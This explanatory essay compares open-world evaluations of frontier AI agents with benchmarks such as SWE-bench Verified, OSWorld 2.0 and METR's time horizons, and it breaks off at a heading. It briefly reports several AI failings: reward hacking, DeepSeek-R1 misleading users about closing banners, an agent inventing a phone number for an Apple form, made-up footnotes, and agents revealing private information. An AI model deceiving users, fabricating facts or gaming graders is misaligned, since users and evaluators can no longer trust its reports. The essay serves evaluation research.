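# Open-world evaluations of frontier AI: how they differ from benchmarks, and when a small test with human help is informative

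## What open-world evaluations are and how they differ from benchmarks

An open-world evaluation is a test in which an AI system attempts one or a few long, realistic tasks. People may help the system past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and evaluators judge the result mainly by closely reading what the system did. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues proposed the name in an April 2026 essay, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, and published a paper under the same title in May. They compare these tests with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, usually graded automatically, that give every system a comparable score. Benchmarks are still the main way researchers track what AI can do.

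SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard coding benchmark, consists of 500 problems that users reported in twelve open-source Python projects. For each problem, the AI system receives the report and the project's code from before the fault was fixed, and has to write a fix. A program then runs two sets of tests that the system had no access to. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, and the other checks that nothing else broke. A fix counts only if every test passes (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026), and the score is the percentage of problems solved.

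In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an AI system to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Writing the code was a small part of the job. The system also had to obtain signing certificates, prepare screenshots, write a privacy policy and host it on a public web page, fill in Apple's compliance questionnaires, submit the app and deal with any feedback from Apple's reviewers. It worked on a virtual Mac, with accounts at GitHub, Gmail and Apple's developer programme, and it could ask the researchers for help. After two rehearsals, a single run ended with the app live in the store. The run produced a long record of how the system got it there, but no score that could be compared with another system's.

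### Terms

A model is a trained network, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and on its own it only turns input into output. An agent is a model set up to act over many steps with tools such as a browser, a command line or email. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and instructions and keeps it running. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes about the simplest kind of scaffold, a loop in which the model takes an action, receives the output and a reminder of its remaining budget, and then takes the next action. The app experiment ran Claude Opus 4.6 inside OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that can operate a browser and keep a task going for days.

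Scaffolds affect results considerably. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that Claude 3.7's score on the benchmark rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. GPT-4o scored 23% with one scaffold and 33.2% with another. A result from a benchmark or an open-world evaluation therefore reflects the model and the scaffold together, rather than the model alone.

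The log is the full record of an agent's actions, tool outputs and visible reasoning during a run. On long tasks, a log can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than a person can read, so evaluators usually search it with software.

A test's construct is the ability that the testers want to measure, and construct validity is how well the score reflects that ability. For SWE-bench Verified, the construct is roughly skill at fixing bugs in real software, while the score is a pass rate on 500 old bugs, nearly half of them from a single project, the web framework Django. The score can understate or overstate that skill. OpenAI had engineers check 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests import a function by a name that the problem description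 never gives, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory, which raises scores. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. It has since withdrawn that recommendation, after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken.

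Construct validity matters just as much for the app experiment. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could get through Apple's submission process. A published app is good evidence that it can, but rather weak evidence of skill in software engineering, which they said they were not trying to measure.

Open-world evaluations allow people to help an agent because they are meant to measure its upper bound, the best it can do under favourable conditions, whereas a benchmark average describes its typical attempt. An intervention is any action by a person during a run that changes what the agent can do next. An incidental obstacle is something that stops the agent but is not part of the ability being tested, such as a server crash or a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a system's best performance, through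 budget, tools, prompting and help.

### Five levels of evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues sort evaluations into roughly five levels, each more laborious than the last, from cheap, automatic tests to open-world evaluations.

The first level is single-turn questions, as in GPQA, a well-known set of graduate-level science questions. Such tests often use multiple choice because it is easy to grade, but people rarely use models to answer multiple-choice questions. The second level is open-ended chat, as in WildBench, which takes its requests from real users. These exchanges are more natural but still short. The third level is agent benchmarks scored on outcome, and SWE-bench is the standard example. The agent works through many steps, but only the end state affects the score.

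The fourth level keeps the agent benchmark and adds analysis of the logs. The example is the Time Horizon measure from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, which estimates how long a software task (in human working time) agents can complete. Reading logs shows how an agent succeeded or failed. It can also expose reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the letter of a grading rule without doing the task the rule stands for. Open-world evaluations are the fifth level. An example is the C compiler that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had a team of Claude agents write from scratch in early 2026. (A compiler translates source code into instructions a machine can run.)

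The levels don't really form a single scale, because different things change from one to the next. The task changes between the first level and the third, but it can stay the same between the third and the fourth, since anyone who has the logs from a SWE-bench run can read them. At the fifth level, the task, the setting, the number of tasks, the rules on help and the grading all tend to change at once, so when an open-world evaluation and a benchmark give conflicting results, it is hard to tell which change explains the difference.

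The later levels do not replace the earlier ones. Kapoor and colleagues present open-world evaluations as a complement to benchmarks, and in the essay they say they do not consider such tests categorically more informative. One reason is that a test run once or twice cannot rank models as a benchmark can, because the same agent may vary more from run to run than two agents differ from each other. They also expect open-world evaluations to reveal tasks that agents still fail, which benchmark builders could then use to develop new benchmarks.

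### Five dimensions

Kapoor and colleagues use five dimensions to decide which tests belong at the fifth level. The table applies them to the two tests described above.

| Dimension | SWE-bench Verified | The App Store experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness: does the test take place among live users, services or platforms? | No. Epoch AI runs it in a sealed container with no network access and deletes the project history that contains the human fix. | Yes. The agent dealt with the real App Store and Apple's own review. |
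| Complexity and duration: would the task take a person days or weeks, over many steps that depend on one another? | No. An experienced engineer could do about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. | Partly. The process usually takes several days, much of it spent waiting for Apple. |
| Number of tasks: is there one task, or few enough to inspect closely? | 500 tasks | One task |
| Human intervention: may people help with incidental obstacles, beyond setting things up? | No. The model works alone until it submits a fix or exhausts its budget. | Yes, and the researchers recorded each intervention. |
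| Method of evaluation: does the result rest mainly on close analysis of logs? | No. It is the share of tasks that pass the hidden tests. | Partly. Publication was the main criterion; log analysis supplied most of the other findings. |

The contrast is imperfect even in this pair, which is about as clear an example as one could pick. The agent needed only 45 minutes to build and submit the app, then waited ten days for Apple's approval. The main criterion, whether Apple published the app, is as simple to grade as a unit test.

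That is tolerable because Kapoor and colleagues classify a test by its overall pattern across all five dimensions. They left the criteria loose on purpose, since there is no sharp line between a long benchmark task and an open-world evaluation. They give no weights and no minimum number of dimensions that a test has to satisfy, so two careful people could agree on every fact about a test and still classify it differently.

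### Borderline cases

Some open-world evaluations take place in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps an agent's actions away from outside systems. Two examples are Carlini's compiler project and the run of the video game *Pokémon Red* by Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic began livestreaming in February 2025. Kapoor and colleagues count both as open-world because each is a single long-running task with human intervention and qualitative evaluation.

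It is unclear whether the *Pokémon* run meets the criterion on human intervention. The same researchers' survey of ten open-world evaluations from February 2025 to March 2026 lists the human role in that run as setup only, but their fourth dimension explicitly requires more than setup. People may have been allowed to step in and never needed to, which would fit because the dimension concerns permission, but the survey doesn't make this clear. Taken at face value, the run falls short on openness and human help, and qualifies because of the other three dimensions. Five of the ten tests in the survey have the same setup-only label. Human help is one of the sharpest differences on paper between open-world evaluations and benchmarks, yet half of these leading examples seem to have run without it after setup.

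GDPval is harder to classify. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks that OpenAI built with professionals in 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and a few would take weeks. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, experts from the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled work by people and models, spending over an hour on each comparison on average. Kapoor and colleagues consider this structure very similar to an open-world evaluation, except that the graders read only the finished work and not the logs.

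The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the same 220 tasks differently. In its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, agents with a command line and web access produce the work, and blind comparisons between their answers yield an Elo rating, which chess uses to turn wins and losses into a single number. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies one run per task and a panel of judges. Kapoor and colleagues, writing about GDPval-AA in the spring, described the grading as automated by a language model and put it close to the outcome-only benchmarks. On their account, the same task can move between levels depending on who grades it and how.

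Judged on the five dimensions, the expert-graded version of GDPval is a benchmark with unusually good and expensive grading. It has hundreds of tasks, nobody steps in during a run, and the headline result is a win rate. Patwardhan and colleagues call the tasks "precisely-specified and one-shot, not interactive", and they give the model the full context, which a person at work would often have to find. GDPval resembles an open-world evaluation only in the length of its tasks and its use of human judgement, and this resemblance is fairly superficial.

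The last case is a deployment in which measuring the agents is secondary. Anthropic used agents to look for security vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser, mainly to get the flaws fixed. The two versions of the proposal differ slightly on whether such work counts as an open-world evaluation. In the April essay, Kapoor and colleagues still count it *if* someone has systematically and publicly documented the agent's role, including which parts the agent did, which parts human experts did, and the end result. In the May paper, they count it *only when* the agent's role is systematically and publicly documented, and they drop the list of what the documentation should contain.

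Read strictly, the essay treats documentation as enough for a deployment to count as an evaluation, while the paper treats it as necessary and leaves open whether anything else is required. This difference in substance is probably unintended. Neither version states whether the Firefox work qualifies. Oddly, under both wordings a deployment can become an evaluation after the fact, once somebody publishes a proper account of it. Requiring documentation is still sensible for readers trying to learn what agents can do, because an impressive result is weak evidence of an agent's ability without a record of who did what.

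### The origin of the term and of CRUX

All of these efforts predate the name. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, led the proposal with his doctoral student Kapoor. In Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026), he says that many teams began running such tests at about the same time, which he takes as a sign of "pent-up demand" for new ways to evaluate AI. The essay had seventeen authors (the paper added one more) from universities, government, civil society and industry, and several of them had already run tests of this kind.

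The earlier tests lacked a shared method. According to Kapoor and colleagues, almost every published one was missing at least one of four things: a clearly defined construct, a record of human interventions, public logs, or an account of cost alongside capability. They founded CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run open-world evaluations regularly with all four. The App Store experiment was the first. They planned a new one every one to two months, on subjects including AI research, AI governance and physical tasks, with funding from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Princeton AI Lab.

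The second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), followed in July. It introduced shadow evaluations, in which an agent tackles the research question of an unpublished paper without access to the paper, and the people who wrote the paper judge the agent's work. The review is not blind, because the judges know that an agent did the work and have already answered the question in their own way. But researchers can repeat the test on stronger agents whenever they find new unpublished papers and willing authors, which makes it more standardised than most open-world evaluations.

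## The case for open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues argue for open-world evaluations because benchmark scores can overstate or understate an agent's ability. An agent may score well without having the ability the testers care about, or score badly at something it can do. These errors have different causes and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 60% is too high or too low.

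OpenAI found both errors in SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. In 35.5% of the 138 hard problems its engineers checked, the tests require a coding detail that a correct fix doesn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that aren't in the problem description. For example, one problem is based on a code change that fixed three bugs. The tests check for all three fixes, but the description covers only one bug, so models often fixed that bug and still failed.

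Faults like these lower scores, but models can also score higher by remembering a project or its fixes from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's visible reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the project's later release history. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question other models about what they remembered. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including the line numbers of the change, when given only the problem's ID.

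The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of those would score about 84%, only slightly above the best score at the time. This figure is rough, because OpenAI did not check the other 362 problems and some of the faulty ones are solvable. Still, it makes it plausible that, as OpenAI concluded, further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

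One failed benchmark is not enough reason to switch to a different kind of test. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, calls the benchmark's retirement the most visible case of a problem that researchers had pointed out for years, but he proposes keeping leaderboards and requiring a published audit trail for each. Kapoor and colleagues think the problem is harder to fix, because many faults appear only when a more capable model finds a shortcut. The benchmark's builders then have to release a new version, which can take months, and rerun all the older models, or they lose the comparison over time that made the benchmark useful. In an open-world evaluation, testers can find faults in a rehearsal or step in during the run.

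### How scores can overstate ability

To grade a task automatically, someone has to specify exactly what counts as success. Reinforcement learning, a method developers use to train agents, needs the same specification. The model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts the grader accepted. A task that suits a benchmark therefore also suits training. Kapoor and colleagues write that training runs increasingly resemble benchmarks, and that leading evaluation platforms such as Harbor double as training platforms. Keeping the test problems secret helps only partly, because a model may have trained on very similar ones.

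The first half of this argument is nearly true by definition, but the second half is an empirical claim. Kapoor and colleagues say that developers *could* train on data from the benchmarks these platforms host, but they give no figures for how often this happens or how much it inflates scores. Training on a type of task can also teach the skill itself, so a model that has practised on thousands of bugs may be better at fixing bugs. Scores overstate ability only if the gains don't carry over to work outside the benchmark. OpenAI's evidence doesn't settle this, because remembering a particular fix is different from having practised on similar ones.

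Kapoor and colleagues mention one case in which a higher score clearly does not mean greater ability. A model that always guesses gets higher accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions, but it is less helpful to a doctor, who needs to know when the model is unsure.

They also argue that benchmarks leave out the messy parts of real work, such as vague instructions, unexpected events, and other people with their own standards. For example, in a real project, a maintainer (one of the people who decide what goes into the code) reads each proposed change, called a pull request or PR, and may refuse to merge it. SWE-bench Verified requires no such approval.

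Measurements from METR support this part of the argument. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

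Maintainers can be picky and inconsistent, so the researchers also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Whitfill and colleagues therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average about 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. After allowing for noise in their decisions, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of their objections concerned style or project conventions. Others were more serious, because the change did not properly fix the bug or broke other code, even though it passed every test.

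If developers were training towards the tests at the expense of real skill, the gap should widen over time. Whitfill and colleagues found that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When they kept only the models that were the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. So there is strong evidence that the benchmark overstated how much usable code these agents wrote, but only weak evidence that the overstatement was growing.

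Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, approached the question from the other end, by giving agents his own work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), he starts from GDPval. Models reached parity with human experts soon after its release, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted, and Ho infers that the benchmark misses much of what real jobs involve. That inference is a bit quick. Slow adoption would produce the same pattern even if the scores were accurate, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves hold that adoption lags behind ability. Ho's three tasks are more informative:

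- **Rebuilding a web page.** Claude Code had to replicate an interactive page for an economic model with more than forty parameters. It produced a working site that looked good, but many of the predictions differed vastly from those of the real model, and some features were missing.
- **Writing an article.** Claude Opus 4.5 received survey data and had to write a newsletter article about the results. After two rounds of feedback, totalling around forty comments, the article still had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again from scratch.
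- **Publishing an article.** An agent had to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch AI's website, which takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, struggled even to copy and paste the text. ChatGPT Atlas moved the main text to Substack, then left out some of the footnotes and made up the ones it included.

The failures were partly about formatting and operating a screen, but also about getting facts right, which is harder to dismiss as a problem with the interface. Ho chose tasks that he expected to be difficult and judged the results himself, so they can't show how far any particular benchmark overstates ability. They do show agents failing at ordinary office work at a time when they matched experts on GDPval. (The survey by Kapoor and colleagues lists the human role in Ho's tests as setup only, which overlooks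 the forty comments.)

Ho's results describe agents of early 2026. Since then, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents have clearly improved at operating a screen, but by his argument, one would have to test them on his footnotes to find out whether they can now handle them.

### How scores can understate ability

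Benchmarks can also understate what agents can do, because a benchmark needs many tasks and its builders can't spend much on each. Carlini's C compiler cost about $20,000 and the App Store experiment about $1,000. At those prices, a benchmark of 500 tasks would cost between $500,000 and $10 million for every model tested. Benchmark tasks therefore tend to be short and cheap, which leaves untested what agents could do with a larger budget.

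Better test conditions can raise scores even on short tasks. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified. When it reran key models, their scores rose significantly. The upgrade changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the higher token limits.

Averaging also hides what an agent can do at its best. If an agent succeeds at a task once in ten attempts, a benchmark gives it 10%. But someone who can make twenty independent attempts, and can recognise a good result, will get at least one success about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Kapoor and colleagues see no need for a large set of tasks to find the upper bound of an agent's abilities.

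Finally, agents run into incidental obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from users, compared agents head to head on the live web, and had people give feedback on individual steps. It identified three consistent kinds of failure: solving CAPTCHAs, closing pop-up banners, and going directly to a web address. Kapoor and colleagues cite this work as evidence that scores on web benchmarks depend on how often an agent encounters a CAPTCHA. Having a person solve each CAPTCHA isn't practical when every new model is tested on hundreds of tasks.

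The example is good, but whether an evaluator should help depends on what the test is meant to measure. Solving a CAPTCHA has nothing to do with whether an agent can compare flight prices, but closing a banner is a normal part of using the web. Anupam and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 consistently misled users about whether it had closed banners, which an evaluator who closed every banner by hand would have missed.

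Showing that obstacles stop agents is also different from measuring how much they lower scores. For CAPTCHAs, one could measure this by running the same tasks with and without a person to solve them. Whitfill and colleagues made a small check of this kind for faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. They had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one problem. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which picked out problems that a strong model kept failing and examined whether the tests were fair. Whitfill and colleagues examined whether the agents' changes were any good, and a change can be bad even when the test is unfair. Their check suggests that the tests rarely denied these particular agents a pass they deserved. Faulty tests could lower the scores of stronger agents more, because those agents get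 more of the hard problems right.

### Why the upper bound matters

Kapoor and colleagues care about an agent's best performance mainly because it may inform policymakers. Something that an agent can do today only at great expense, or with a person's help, may soon be cheap and common. Institutions need the lead time between an ability's first demonstration and its widespread use to change their rules and build defences, so the earlier they hear about it, the better. An average score can easily miss a new ability, because one success in fifty attempts hardly changes it.

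Kapoor and colleagues' own App Store run cost roughly $1,000, but building and submitting the app took only $25 of that. Almost all the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had approved the app, so checking less often would remove most of the cost. Setting up the agent took about eight hours of work and $50, but a spammer could use the same setup for thousands of apps. The researchers therefore warned Apple four weeks before they published.

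In this case, the expensive demonstration already contained a cheaper version of the same ability. The cost of the C compiler, however, will fall only if models become cheaper or more efficient. The early-warning argument depends on the forecast that they will, which is reasonable but uncertain.

Evidence about the upper bound is most useful where a few successes are enough to do harm or good, as in spam or the search for security flaws. A spammer doesn't mind if Apple rejects nine apps out of ten. In security, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's work on finding vulnerabilities with AI could prompt the operators of critical infrastructure to adopt AI for defence. For questions about jobs and productivity, the typical attempt matters more. A company that wants an agent to handle its payroll, for example, would have a serious problem if one attempt in ten went wrong.

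Open-world evaluations appeal to evaluators and researchers more for the logs than for the upper bound. For example, a pass-or-fail result from the App Store run would not have shown that the agent, without prompting, began handing its status checks to subagents and keeping shorter memory files, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

AI developers have a more immediate reason to be interested, because their benchmarks are becoming too easy for their models. Kapoor and colleagues quote the system card (the report on testing and risks that a developer publishes with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to the card, the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". Its scores are so close to the maximum that these tests can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one, and Anthropic has to rely on noisier methods. Kapoor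 and colleagues want developers to let outside testers run open-world evaluations, and to give them access to models before release and legal protection for safety tests that would otherwise break the terms of service. The saturation is an observed fact, but whether open-world evaluations are the right response is open to argument, since developers could build harder benchmarks instead.

### Typical attempts and best attempts

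Benchmark scores can overstate or understate what agents can do, and the two errors call for different tests. If scores are too high, evaluators should watch agents work under ordinary conditions, with a normal budget and no human help, over enough attempts to learn how often they fail. If scores are too low, evaluators should spend freely, help with obstacles and look at the best result. The App Store run was a test of the second kind. It showed that an agent could get an app published with a little help, but not how often an agent would manage this alone, so it can't correct a score that is too high.

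The best evidence of overstatement comes from tests of the first kind. Ho spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task, to reflect how he actually uses AI at work, and he says he could have done a lot more to improve the results. The agents in the maintainer study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review. Whitfill and colleagues say they are not claiming that agents can't write code that maintainers would accept, and they think better prompting could fix many of the problems. The rejected changes could therefore be evidence both that the benchmark overstates what agents usually deliver and that one unaided attempt understates what they could deliver with help.

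Kapoor and colleagues see part of this difficulty. They call the maintainer study valuable but say it doesn't address the upper bound, which they regard as the more important question. Their case is somewhat lopsided because the most careful measurement they cite supports the claim that benchmarks overstate ability, but they designed their own tests around the claim that benchmarks understate it, for which the evidence is mostly examples and reasoning.

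A single project could in principle answer both questions by running the same task many times, first without help and then with it. As a step in this direction, Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate per dollar, or over many attempts, alongside the best result where feasible. At the original prices, twenty runs would cost about $20,000 for the App Store task and about $400,000 for the C compiler.

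## The case for better benchmarks and controlled trials

The App Store run cost about $1,000. For the same amount, an evaluator could test an agent on roughly 150 professional tasks from a recent benchmark, and anyone else could test another agent on the same tasks. People who favour benchmarks can admit that benchmarks have faults and argue that they are worth fixing, because shared tests let researchers compare agents in a way that a single showcase can't.

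### What shared tests make possible

The statistician David Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, argues that machine learning has progressed rapidly because its researchers share data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete on common challenges. A challenge consists of a public dataset, a fixed measure of performance, a group of competitors and a public leaderboard. When a field does all three, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, then change one thing and see whether the result improves. Donoho thinks progress is notably slower in fields that lack even one of these practices.

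Machine translation is an early example. American funding for it largely ended in the 1960s, after the engineer John Pierce judged that researchers in the field were too easily impressed by attractive theories. Funding recovered in the 1980s, when research teams began working on the same data and a referee scored their systems on unseen texts.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a recent benchmark of long desktop tasks from XLANG Lab and its collaborators. The team released the tasks, the websites and the scoring program in June. By August, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) had reported results for a new scaffold on the same release, with the original scoring. The new scaffold could use a command line as well as the screen, which most of the official runs could not. The scores therefore aren't quite comparable, but anyone can see how the setups differed.

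Kapoor and colleagues released the full logs of the App Store run, so outsiders can check their analysis. Nobody can repeat the run itself, because Apple's rules, reviewers and queue keep changing. Kapoor and colleagues concede that two groups running nominally similar evaluations can get incomparable results. They accept this because they think standardisation is part of what stops benchmarks from measuring real ability. It is still a serious drawback. If one agent publishes an app in spring and another publishes a more complicated app in autumn, with different help and a different budget, a reader can't tell how much of the difference is progress.

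### Longer and messier benchmarks

If benchmark tasks are too short and tidy, one answer is to build better ones. In early 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or more, with private test sets to prevent contamination. (It has since become Coefficient Giving, one of the funders of CRUX, so it has backed both approaches.)

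Several benchmarks published since June 2026 make some progress by basing their tasks on real work or real requests. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) turns projects that professionals had already completed into tasks for agents. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) builds everyday tasks from patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs | Best full-completion score in the paper |
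| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108, with a median of about 1.6 hours of human work | Up to 500 steps per task | 20.6% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490, of which 150 are public and 323 await final checks | Up to five hours per task; some agents had three runs | 24.0% on the public tasks (GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold) |
| ShellBench | 100 | 84,600 attempts by 19 models in five scaffolds | 62.5% (GPT-6 Astra, averaged over scaffolds and effort settings) |

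A fourth, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. It directly addresses the gap that the maintainer study found in SWE-bench Verified. In a comparison that Anthropic published in November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%. The benchmark applies a stricter standard, but only to code.

OSWorld 2.0 is the most serious attempt to include the complications of real work in a benchmark. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim in an old reimbursement portal. It must find the correct amount among poor receipts, recover missing employee details from an earlier report, adjust when an email changes the task halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The team built its own versions of 31 web services, so the agent doesn't face anti-bot checks or changing page layouts.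 A simulated user answers the agent's questions from a limited set of facts. This design removes many incidental obstacles without a person having to step in.

The OSWorld team also analysed how the agents failed. The agents were good at individual actions but forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking, and skipped checks. They used less than 7% of their budget to find and repair their own errors. Reading a benchmark's logs can thus also provide the kind of detail that Kapoor and colleagues present as a strength of open-world evaluations.

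Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen since its release, but it's hard to say by how much. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reports 73% for an agent called Sai. If these figures count only fully completed tasks, the best score has more than tripled from 20.6%. If they include partial credit, they should be compared with Claude Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, and the rise is much smaller. The two sources also differ on GPT-5.6 Sol, with Cross reporting 62.57% and OpenAI 65.7%. Scores on a shared benchmark are comparable only if people run it and report the results in the same way.

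Training towards the test is a harder problem. Sun and colleagues keep about 90% of their tasks private and plan to rotate some into the public set over time. This makes it harder for a model to memorise answers, but it reduces the openness that Donoho values and doesn't stop a developer from training on similar tasks. Koc and colleagues built the ShellBench tasks as reinforcement learning environments in the Harbor format, with a method that the data company Parsewave has also used to make training tasks for leading AI labs. This is a concrete case of the overlap between benchmarks and training that worries Kapoor and colleagues, though it doesn't show that anyone's score is inflated.

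Benchmark designers must also still specify success in advance. Sun and colleagues reject a task like "design an RPG game with monsters" because there is nothing objective to check. They would accept the task of reproducing a particular existing game, since a program can compare the copy with the original. Their benchmark can therefore include long professional projects only when somebody already knows what the result should look like.

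Strict grading causes a different problem in ShellBench, where an agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant that suits a group's budget, schedule and diets, and name the files that support the choice. Agents picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed in only 220. In another 518, they failed solely because they didn't name the required files. These failures are fair because naming the files was part of the request, but the 26% pass rate alone gives a poor idea of how well agents choose restaurants.

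An AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, grades 90 of the 100 tasks and also ranks third on the benchmark. Koc and colleagues had people check a sample of its verdicts on individual criteria. The people agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. Since one wrong fail is enough to make a whole attempt fail, the scores may be too low, although nobody compared verdicts on whole tasks. Older benchmarks had cruder faults. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that *τ*-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes. The paper finds that such faults can misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so a true score of 30% could be reported as 60%. It includes a checklist to help benchmark builders avoid them.

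With these reservations, ShellBench can measure things that a showcase can't. Across the 18 models that ran in every scaffold, the median gap between the best and worst model in the same scaffold was 47.9 points, while the median gap between the best and worst scaffold for the same model was 8.3. Among the five best models, the two gaps were similar, at 7.9 and 9.6 points. Koc and colleagues also found that 11.2% of the attempts that got everything factually right still broke a safety rule, for example by revealing private information. In the App Store run, the agent invented a phone number for Apple's review form, and the researchers learned of it from the logs. A benchmark can count lapses like this over thousands of attempts if its builders anticipated them.

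These benchmarks are least useful for estimating the upper bound of what agents can do. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its individual attempts. It passed at least one of three attempts on 75.1% of tasks, and all three on 48.8%. These figures are more informative than an average alone, although *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) notes that some of the variation may come from the judge. GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose from 50.5% at its lowest effort setting to 66.4% at its highest. But the three attempts cost about a dollar each, compared with the $20,000 spent on the C compiler. Agents' Last Exam costs $3 to $10 per run, and on its hardest tier no agent solved more than one task in 38. Neither benchmark measures what the same agents could do with a hundred times the budget and a person to help when they got stuck.

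### Trends across many tasks

Another weakness of benchmarks is that a percentage score means little once the tasks change. METR's Time Horizon measure addresses this by expressing an agent's ability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

First, skilled people attempt the tasks, and the time they need becomes the measure of each task's length. Agents then attempt the same tasks. For each agent, the researchers fit a curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the task's length, *t*:

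p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, an agent with a one-hour horizon and β = 1 succeeds at 73% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 27% of two-hour tasks. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent can reliably do work that takes a person an hour, and it isn't how long the agent itself takes.

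Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons against the models' release dates and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A collection of showcases could not yield such a figure, because nobody would know how to place a C compiler and a published app on one scale.

The method needs tasks that agents fail, and these are running out. METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the App Store run, still succeeded at more than 80% of the suite. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours. Only a dozen or so tasks were left that the best models couldn't do reliably, which is too few to locate the middle of the curve. The shortage will get worse as models improve unless METR keeps adding longer tasks, and calibrating those takes a lot of specialist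 time. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

### Randomised trials

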